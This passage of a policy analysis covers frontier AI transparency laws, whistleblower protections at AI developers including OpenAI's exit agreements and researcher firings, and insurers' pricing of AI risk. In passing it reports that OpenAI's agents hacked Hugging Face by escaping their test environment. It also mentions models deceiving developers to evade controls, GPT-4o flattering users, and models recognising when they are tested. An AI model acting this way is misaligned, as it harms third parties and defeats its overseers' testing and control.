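Silence carries even less legal risk after the sale. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. A listed developer that says nothing about its plan for very powerful AI therefore runs less risk under that rule than one that publishes a plan and gets something wrong.

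### Employees and campaigners helped to pass these laws

Legal duties and private pressure can support each other. Once the law requires a company to follow its published framework, an employee who sees it break a promise in that framework can report a violation of law, and a bank can write the framework into a contract. People outside government also helped get these laws passed.

California's first attempt, SB 1047 in 2024, would have required developers to have a full safety protocol before training, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, then signed a public statement supporting it. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing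 that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and SB 53 drew on their report.

The employees lost that fight, but they showed that many people building these systems would accept regulation their employers opposed. It is hard to say how much this helped SB 53, since Wiener was already committed to the subject. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill. Its supporters included labor unions, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo runs.

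Buyers gave SB 53 less support. The University of California, which presumably buys a good deal of AI, supported the bill, but it had another reason to do so, because the bill included a public computing cluster that the university might host. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members include many ordinary business customers, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. No insurance company appears by name on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents.

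Outside experts had a more direct role in Europe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the code's safety chapter, and Markus Anderljung of the research organization GovAI was a vice-chair.

Developers and their trade groups fought over the details. The chamber wrote its SB 53 letter with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Amazon. They complained that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, that hackers might steal the risk summaries from the state, and that a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error. The point about small companies is fair, and the experts Newsom appointed had made it too. The complaint about the fine is weaker, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it.

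Legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the law probably required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

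New York's law shrank in the same way. Hochul objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and the penalty for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

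Neither California's law nor New York's final RAISE Act requires independent audits. California's legislators deleted a requirement that would have started in 2030. California's wording replaced much of the RAISE Act's own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers have to say how far third parties were involved in assessing each model, but they can still choose those third parties and decide how much they see.

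## Whether employees can speak without losing their jobs or shares

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped this requirement within a week of the press reporting it, before any of the laws on safety frameworks took effect.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units entitling them to a share of future profits. The units vested over several years, after which an employee would normally own them for good. But under the company's paperwork, anyone who left had to sign a release giving up legal claims against OpenAI within 60 days or lose even vested units. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, whose existence the signer could not reveal. Many employees learned of these terms only as they were leaving.

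Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, risking vested equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Vox reported the agreement's terms on May 17, 2024. The next day, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause that allowed it and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and that Altman had signed, though he may have signed them without reading every line.

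On May 23 OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. OpenAI could still punish critics by leaving them out of share sales. Its shares didn't trade on an exchange, so staff could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale. In June it said that former employees could sell on the same terms as current ones.

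By the four tests for whether pressure worked, this is a strong case. Critics specifically wanted OpenAI to leave the shares alone and release people from the agreements, and OpenAI did both in writing, on a known date. No new law explains the timing, and Altman named the clause when he apologized for it. The change also seems to have lasted, since Jacob Coxon kept his OpenAI shares after attacking the company in September 2026. It even spread a little in July 2024, when Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

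The critics had an advantage that a campaign for safety plans would lack. Every OpenAI employee with vested units might leave one day, so the threat to Kokotajlo's money was also a threat to theirs. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping the clause, and keeping it could have lost the company the trust of its whole staff, including people with no interest in AI risk. Former employees still had a duty to protect confidential information, so they could say that OpenAI was reckless but could not necessarily publish the evidence.

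In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. They alleged that the contracts had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule bars companies, whether private or listed, from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle charges that its separation agreements made people waive such rewards.

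OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No SEC penalty against the company over the complaint has become public. The main changes came before the complaint, so it is hard to credit the complaint with them.

Vested shares are now fairly safe at OpenAI, so dismissal is the bigger financial threat. Employees who lose their jobs normally also lose any unvested shares, which can be worth more than their salary at a fast-growing AI company.

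### Which employees California protects

In California, an employer can usually fire someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees for certain reports, but the protection depends on the employee's job. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report that a developer has broken SB 53, while only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk and no law has been broken.

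A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". In FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and the kind of dangerous deception by a model that developers have to report to the state. An employee who tests models for help with biological weapons is clearly covered. Coxon knew enough about the technology to worry about it, but he probably would not have been covered because he worked on pretraining.

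Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition unprecedented and too narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. Restricting protection to people who assess risks makes false alarms less likely. But engineers outside the safety teams also see things go wrong, and a company can limit who qualifies by deciding whose job description includes risk.

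The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The same high threshold of casualties or damage applies here as in the law's publication duties.

The statute also limits who can receive the report. FindLaw's copy lists the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer can't use a contract to block these reports, but it could still ask a departing employee to promise not to criticize it in the press. SB 53 would therefore have outlawed only part of OpenAI's old exit agreement.

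Large developers must also let covered employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response, and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. It must also remind employees of their rights in writing each year. These requirements should make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, though in a small team the details may reveal who made it.

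The public will learn little from these reports. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the law exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records act. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the information to be anonymized and aggregated. Because there are so few frontier developers, this requirement may leave little to publish.

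An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. However, Tech Policy Press criticizes the law for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for bringing claims.

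Better rules of proof are useful because companies rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation would be hard to prove in her case. SB 53's special protections probably wouldn't help her, because harm to children from a consumer product, though serious, doesn't fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

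### Federal law, New York and Europe

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but protections for private employees mostly depend on particular kinds of wrongdoing, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Staff at listed companies, which now include Anthropic, can report suspected securities fraud. To be protected this way, an AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous would have to show that the company had also misled its investors.

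Another federal law, from 2016, lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That removes one threat an employer could make, but it doesn't protect someone who is worried about conduct that is legal.

Unlike most states, New York has a general labor law that protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This partly makes up for the lack of whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act.

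Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard to AI companies nationwide. It would cover employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation claims into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own protections. None had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August, and there has been no sign of passage since.

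They use the Hugging Face breach to show what a federal law would add. If an OpenAI employee had realized beforehand that a model might escape its test environment and had warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. A covered employee in California could have tried to invoke SB 53, but would have needed reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The actual breach killed nobody and is not known to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. Under Grassley's bill, a danger to public safety or national security would have been enough.

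A 2019 European Union directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since August 2, 2026 these have included the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It usually requires the employer to prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

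A European employee can even go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities received a report but took no appropriate action within the time allowed, or when the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. European law allows reports to a much wider range of recipients than California's law does, but the report must still concern a suspected breach of EU law. It is also doubtful that this helps a researcher in San Francisco, because national laws in Europe may not stop an American employer from firing an American employee.

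SB 53, by contrast, applies only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. Google DeepMind's staff in London generally fall outside both systems, but they can rely on a 1998 British law that protects reports of danger to health or safety, including some disclosures to journalists under strict conditions.

### Two employees report a skipped test

Suppose a large developer in California promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. A team skips the test to meet a launch date.

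A risk evaluator who tells the state attorney general that the company broke its own framework is making about the safest report an AI employee can make. The evaluator is a covered employee, and the attorney general is on the list of recipients. Breaking the framework also violates SB 53, so the evaluator doesn't have to show that the model would have caused a disaster. If the company fires the evaluator soon afterward, the firing will be hard to defend.

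If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the company may not have violated anything by skipping the test. The evaluator would have to argue that skipping it created a specific and substantial danger, which is hard to show because nobody knows how dangerous the model is without the test. A vague framework therefore makes it riskier for staff to report problems. A detailed safety plan would help employees just as a detailed framework does, if the law required the company to follow it.

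A sales employee hears about the same skipped test from a colleague and tells a journalist. Sales staff aren't covered employees, so they have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *Labor Code 1102.5 California* (Smith, 2026) describes that law as covering almost every employer in the state and protecting reports about violations of almost any law. If the framework promised the test, the sales employee could have told the attorney general with good legal protection. But the general law doesn't protect reports to journalists either. The company could probably fire the employee for disclosing confidential information, and might also sue.

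Going to the attorney general first would help only partly. The company could say that it fired the employee for talking to the journalist, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason. But in an EU country, the employee might be safe if the authorities had done nothing and EU law required the test.

There are sensible reasons to prefer regulators to journalists, who may hear only one side and can't undo publication. An attorney general can demand documents and keep dangerous technical details secret. But the public may never hear about the evaluator's protected report, and the sales employee, who did inform the public, could lose their job for it. If the attorney general took no action, California law would give the evaluator no further protected way to warn the public.

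### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

Most people try to fix a problem inside their organization before they go to a regulator. About three-quarters of the people who have received SEC whistleblower awards did so. Companies' internal policies therefore matter, but outsiders often can't read them.

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, started a campaign called Publish Your Policies. Five of the six companies it had examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the dispute over its exit agreements. The organizers also asked companies to report how well their whistleblowing systems worked and what happened to the people who used them, which no major AI company was doing.

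The campaigners had a good argument that publishing whistleblowing policies would do companies little harm. The policies explain procedures and legal rights, which wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Publication would let prospective employees compare companies and let lawyers spot gaps. The organizers also believed that several of the policies violated the EU directive, in which case a company might keep its policy private to hide the violation.

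Insiders told the initiative that many staff didn't know, understand or trust their company's system. One was uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected an official report to lead to subtle consequences rather than outright dismissal. These interviews can't show how common such fears are, but a company could reduce the discomfort of asking by posting the policy where anyone can read it.

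Of the five companies that had not published, only Anthropic is known to have since met at least part of the campaign's demand, with the policy against retaliation that it updated in March 2026. The demand was specific, so the campaign may have prompted the change, but SB 53 may explain it just as well. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and explain it to their staff. A company that has already written and distributed such a policy loses little by publishing it.

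### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

OpenAI's published policy did not prevent a serious dispute over what its safety staff could say, and to whom. The company had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company similar to an employee's.

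Less than three weeks later, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. In a statement that day, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

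On October 8 the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Each had a different account of what had happened.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". According to Korbak and colleagues, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. They said he had tried to follow the policies in place at the time, and that building trust with the investigators required close contact.

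Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In a separate post, he wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

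Wang's case involved her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given it to her for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked to have the access removed.

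The three also denied giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for a September 1 article about whether OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumors that they shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them.

OpenAI replied on October 9. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not connect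 the misconduct with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The disagreements are over:

- what information each of them shared or saw, and how sensitive it was
- whether OpenAI's rules at the time were clear, as the company says, or still changing, as the researchers say
- whether managers knew about and approved Balesni's outside contacts
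- whether Korbak's communication with METR was the reason for his dismissal, and if so, what was wrong with it
- whether the policy violations were the real reason for the dismissals or an excuse

OpenAI could be right about some of the three cases and wrong about others. Wang's account describes a mistake with an inbox, which has little in common with the other two cases, so the three may not share an explanation. The company may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail, but it could publish the rules it says were clear without revealing anything about the people who allegedly broke them.

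OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* gives Aschenbrenner's account. He said that he had received an official warning for sharing with the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI had questioned him about his loyalty to the company before firing him. He said the alleged leak was a document he had sent to outside researchers for comments. These accounts don't establish whether OpenAI was punishing criticism or enforcing a reasonable rule about secrets.

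The uncertainty can silence people even if OpenAI acted properly. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest response is to tell outsiders less. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also asked it to keep its promise to let evaluators in and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. The request for clear rules is the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has published them.

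### Contact with outside evaluators

The table shows whom an employee can safely tell under the main laws, assuming the report otherwise qualifies.

| Law | Managers | Government | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for covered employees | Yes | California's attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes | Any government or law enforcement agency | No | No |
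| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes | National authorities and EU bodies | No | In limited cases |

METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it about a danger doesn't count as telling the government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models, is part of the Commerce Department and would probably qualify as a federal authority under SB 53. An employee could therefore have more protection for warning the center than for giving METR the same warning, even if METR knew more about the problem.

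Adding evaluators to the list would not have settled the October cases. Whistleblower laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but these disputes were mainly about what Korbak, Balesni and Wang had permission to do in their ordinary work. Korbak was probably a covered employee, but he says he was helping with an investigation his employer had requested, and he does not say he reported a violation or a catastrophic danger to METR. Balesni was negotiating with other companies, and Wang had opened an email.

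They might still have a claim if they had earlier warned a manager about a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. Their letter describes a culture of raising concerns but doesn't identify any such warning.

Routine contact with evaluators probably needs a different sort of protection. A developer could state in its contract with an evaluator which subjects staff may discuss, who can approve exceptions, and that it will not punish anyone for answering the evaluator's questions honestly. It could then publish those terms. The evaluator would also have reason to insist on them, because an investigation is less reliable if staff fear losing their jobs over their answers.

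Such terms matter more now that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised evaluators lasting access. Evaluators who work in a company's offices will hear things in meetings and informal conversations that nobody has cleared for release. If employees have to guess which of those conversations could end their careers, evaluators may learn very little despite their access.

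## Whether insurers can price AI risk and have used their position

Insurers usually know less about an AI developer than evaluators such as METR do, but they have to risk money on their judgments. To reward a careful developer, an insurer first has to estimate how much less that developer will cost it in claims.

### Why AI risk is hard to price

An auto insurer can look up what thousands of similar drivers cost it last year, but AI has produced few claims so far, and the known losses vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cases from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost when its chatbot invented a refund policy to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors. Those two aren't really comparable because the authors sued over copyright, but the sums also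 differ widely among cases about invented facts. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over false statements in its AI search summaries.

Insurers also know little about how their clients use AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues, who cite both surveys in their July 2026 report, call the gap a red flag. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But the trade body that ran the Lloyd's survey conceded that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

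Waiting for more claims won't solve the problem, because AI changes too quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a client's agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start. It can take an insurer a year or more to learn anything useful from claims, and by then few clients still run the system involved.

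The third difficulty is that most clients depend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so one fault could lead thousands of clients to claim at once. That makes the risk harder to insure even if the average loss stays the same.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the number will exceed 20 less than once in 500 years. If every failure comes from one fault in a shared model, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The table's figures are calculated for an insurer that keeps enough capital to cover the bad year and pays investors 8% a year for that capital.

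| | Unrelated failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Capital for a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Break-even premium per client | $11,600 | $90,000 |

The shared fault makes the same average loss nearly eight times as expensive to insure. The real market is somewhere between the two cases, because developers sell several model families that fail in different ways and many companies keep a second supplier ready. But shared faults do happen. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because the model had begun flattering users and reinforcing their delusions.

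Insurers use nine standard tests to decide whether they can cover a risk. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the industry's international think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of them and had difficulty meeting five more. According to CSIS, the failed tests include those on the size of the largest possible loss and on how much better the client knows its own AI than the insurer does.

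Trout and colleagues report an estimate by AIUC, the insurance startup that employs Trout, that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also find that the worst incidents are getting worse, with early disputes over refunds now followed by wrongful death suits. Fewer but larger claims may make an insurer's losses harder to predict, because one bad year can outweigh many good ones.

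### Tests in place of past claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test AI systems directly and use the results in place of the missing claims data. Their formula starts with the cost of a typical failure, the chance of failure per use and the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the client's industry and the risk of a shared fault, and adds a profit margin.

Suppose a bank wants to insure an AI customer service agent. An evaluator runs 10,000 realistic conversations, and the agent promises a refund it shouldn't in five of them. At a million conversations a year, the bank can expect about 500 such promises, which would cost $100,000 at $200 each. The insurer takes off 20% for good safeguards, then adds 50% because errors in finance are expensive, and then another 25% for the risk of a shared fault, which brings the figure to $150,000. With a 10% profit margin,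 the premium is about $167,000. If a new version of the agent makes half as many errors, the insurer can test it and halve the premium without waiting for a year of claims.

This seems a sensible way to price common mistakes. Testers can also attack the system deliberately, known as red teaming, to learn how bad a failure could get. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat the tests regularly and charge less to clients who give testers deeper access. The discount would directly reward openness, although only the insurer and its testers would see the results.

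The method works much less well for rare disasters. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, an insurer would need about three million tests without one. It would also have to assume that the model behaves the same way outside tests, but some models can tell when they are being tested.

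Insurers can also lack access to the models whose risks they need to price. Anthropic has restricted who can use Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that restricted releases and outdated public benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer applying for insurance could give the insurer access to its model, but a company that insures the developer's customers has no such arrangement.

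Trout and colleagues look to cyber insurance for evidence that checking clients is worthwhile. In 2020, when ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the insurers with the lowest and highest claims relative to premiums widened from 53 percentage points to 74. They attribute part of this to better selection and supervision of clients. They may be right, but they chose the best group by its results, so some of those insurers may have been lucky. More encouragingly, a German survey they cite found that cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy cyber insurance may already be more careful.

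Insurers could also fill in the missing history by pooling their records of AI failures. American antitrust law lets them share claims data, but each tends to keep its data private, hoping to price risk better than its rivals. CSIS therefore wants the federal government to run an incident database, which it considers the cheapest of its proposed reforms and the one the others depend on.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

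Most businesses that use AI have never bought insurance for it. They have silent cover, meaning that an older policy may pay for AI losses because it doesn't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover. Insurers had not charged for this cover, and business spending on frontier AI had grown by over 300% in 2025.

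Many insurers are responding with exclusions, clauses that remove a named kind of loss from a policy. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording that insurers can adopt. On January 1, 2026, its exclusions for generative AI took effect in general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions of three forms from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

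| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for a company's products and finished work |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured the customer, the insurer could refuse to pay under CG 40 47. Under CG 40 48, the shop would still be covered for that injury, but not for a defamation suit if the chatbot falsely called someone a thief.

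The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an insurer could invoke this wording even if a plaintiff only alleged that AI was involved.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Approval lets insurers use an exclusion, but the figure doesn't measure how many policies contain one. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that wider use would probably follow the filings.

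Reports from the autumn suggest the market is still changing. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described insurers as split, with no clear standard and a risk of disputes over policies that don't mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance, and that most clients hadn't checked their policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Her new company aims to supply the evidence insurers need to price AI, so it could gain from the shortage, but the other reports are consistent with her claim.

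Some in the industry do not want broad exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that AI had led to very few claims so far. A colleague, Nick Studer, argued that it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers find broader policies easier to sell, but Studer has a good point. If a doctor misses a tumor after reading an AI summary, a court could spend years deciding whether the harm arose from AI.

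Agents make policy wording harder still. In *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Rooprai and Saini (2026) note that cyber insurers had spent years defining what counts as a hack before agents raised new questions. Coverage under some policies depends on the meaning of "user". If a user has to be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by the company's own agent. On July 10, 2026, 11 days before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

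### New policies that cover AI

A few insurers now sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses and promises to pay for them. The products differ a good deal:

- Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when an AI system performs worse than a target that the insurer and the client agreed in advance.
- Armilla AI covers poor performance, invented facts and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per client.
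- AIUC covers up to $50 million per client.
- Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits against medium and large businesses that use generative AI.
- AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for companies that use a service such as ChatGPT.

Some of these insurers influence their clients. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. Underwriters at Beazley require clients to answer a set list of questions about AI governance to get cover, which gives clients without any governance a reason to create some. But these conditions apply to a particular product or to a business that uses AI, and none requires a frontier developer to explain how it will control its future models.

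AXA XL's restriction suggests that insurers prefer clients who control their own models. Such a client can tell the underwriter where its training data came from and how it tested the model, which a company that uses ChatGPT couldn't do. By that reasoning, a frontier developer should be an unusually good client to inspect, but insurers don't have enough money to cover its largest losses. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers cooperate, they could offer billions of dollars of cover to businesses using agents by 2030, but expect the private market to offer virtually nothing for AI catastrophes above $50 billion.

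### What the AIUC-1 standard reaches

AIUC also publishes AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents that businesses use. AIUC first published it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. To earn a certificate, a company must have particular safeguards and meet set scores in tests, which testers repeat every quarter.

To limit invented facts, AIUC-1 calls for filters that check an agent's answers against reliable sources, and for citations that users can see. The company must also pass an outside evaluation. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define and document its own checks, but doesn't mention invented facts. Of the four standards and frameworks that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 makes a certificate depend on test scores.

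Three of the report's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, but readers can check the comparison against the published standards. AIUC would profit if its standard became popular, which could tempt it to make certificates easy to get, but it would also lose money on claims if certified agents kept failing.

AIUC-1 is for companies that sell or deploy agents, many of which build on someone else's model. AIUC's named insurance clients include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The standard has no controls for the suppliers of the underlying models, so a bank could get an agent that runs on Claude certified without anyone examining Anthropic's safety framework. This is reasonable for a standard aimed at the bank, which can add filters and limit what the agent may do but can't change how Anthropic trains Claude. But it means a certificate puts no direct pressure on Anthropic to publish anything.

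The insurance itself may not add pressure on the developer. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because those failures could hit many clients at once and ruin the insurer. But an insurer that follows this advice no longer loses money when a frontier developer makes a mistake, so it has much less reason to care about Anthropic's safety plan than about the bank's filters.

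Such an exclusion is also hard to apply. If the bank's agent gives disastrous advice, the insurer has to work out whether the fault was in Claude or in what the bank built around it. Investigators might run the same prompts on Claude alone, check the bank's instructions and look at the documents the agent retrieved, but without detailed logs they may never find out.

Trout and colleagues hope that model developers will eventually supply insurers with data on how clients use AI, such as which safeguards they have switched on. That could make policies cheaper and quicker to issue. But an insurer that needed OpenAI's data to run its business might hesitate to make demands of OpenAI.

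### What insurance frontier developers have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. According to Dey's Reuters summary of the report, all the sources agreed that the cover was far less than the potential losses from the lawsuits against OpenAI. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" to cover companies that develop models.

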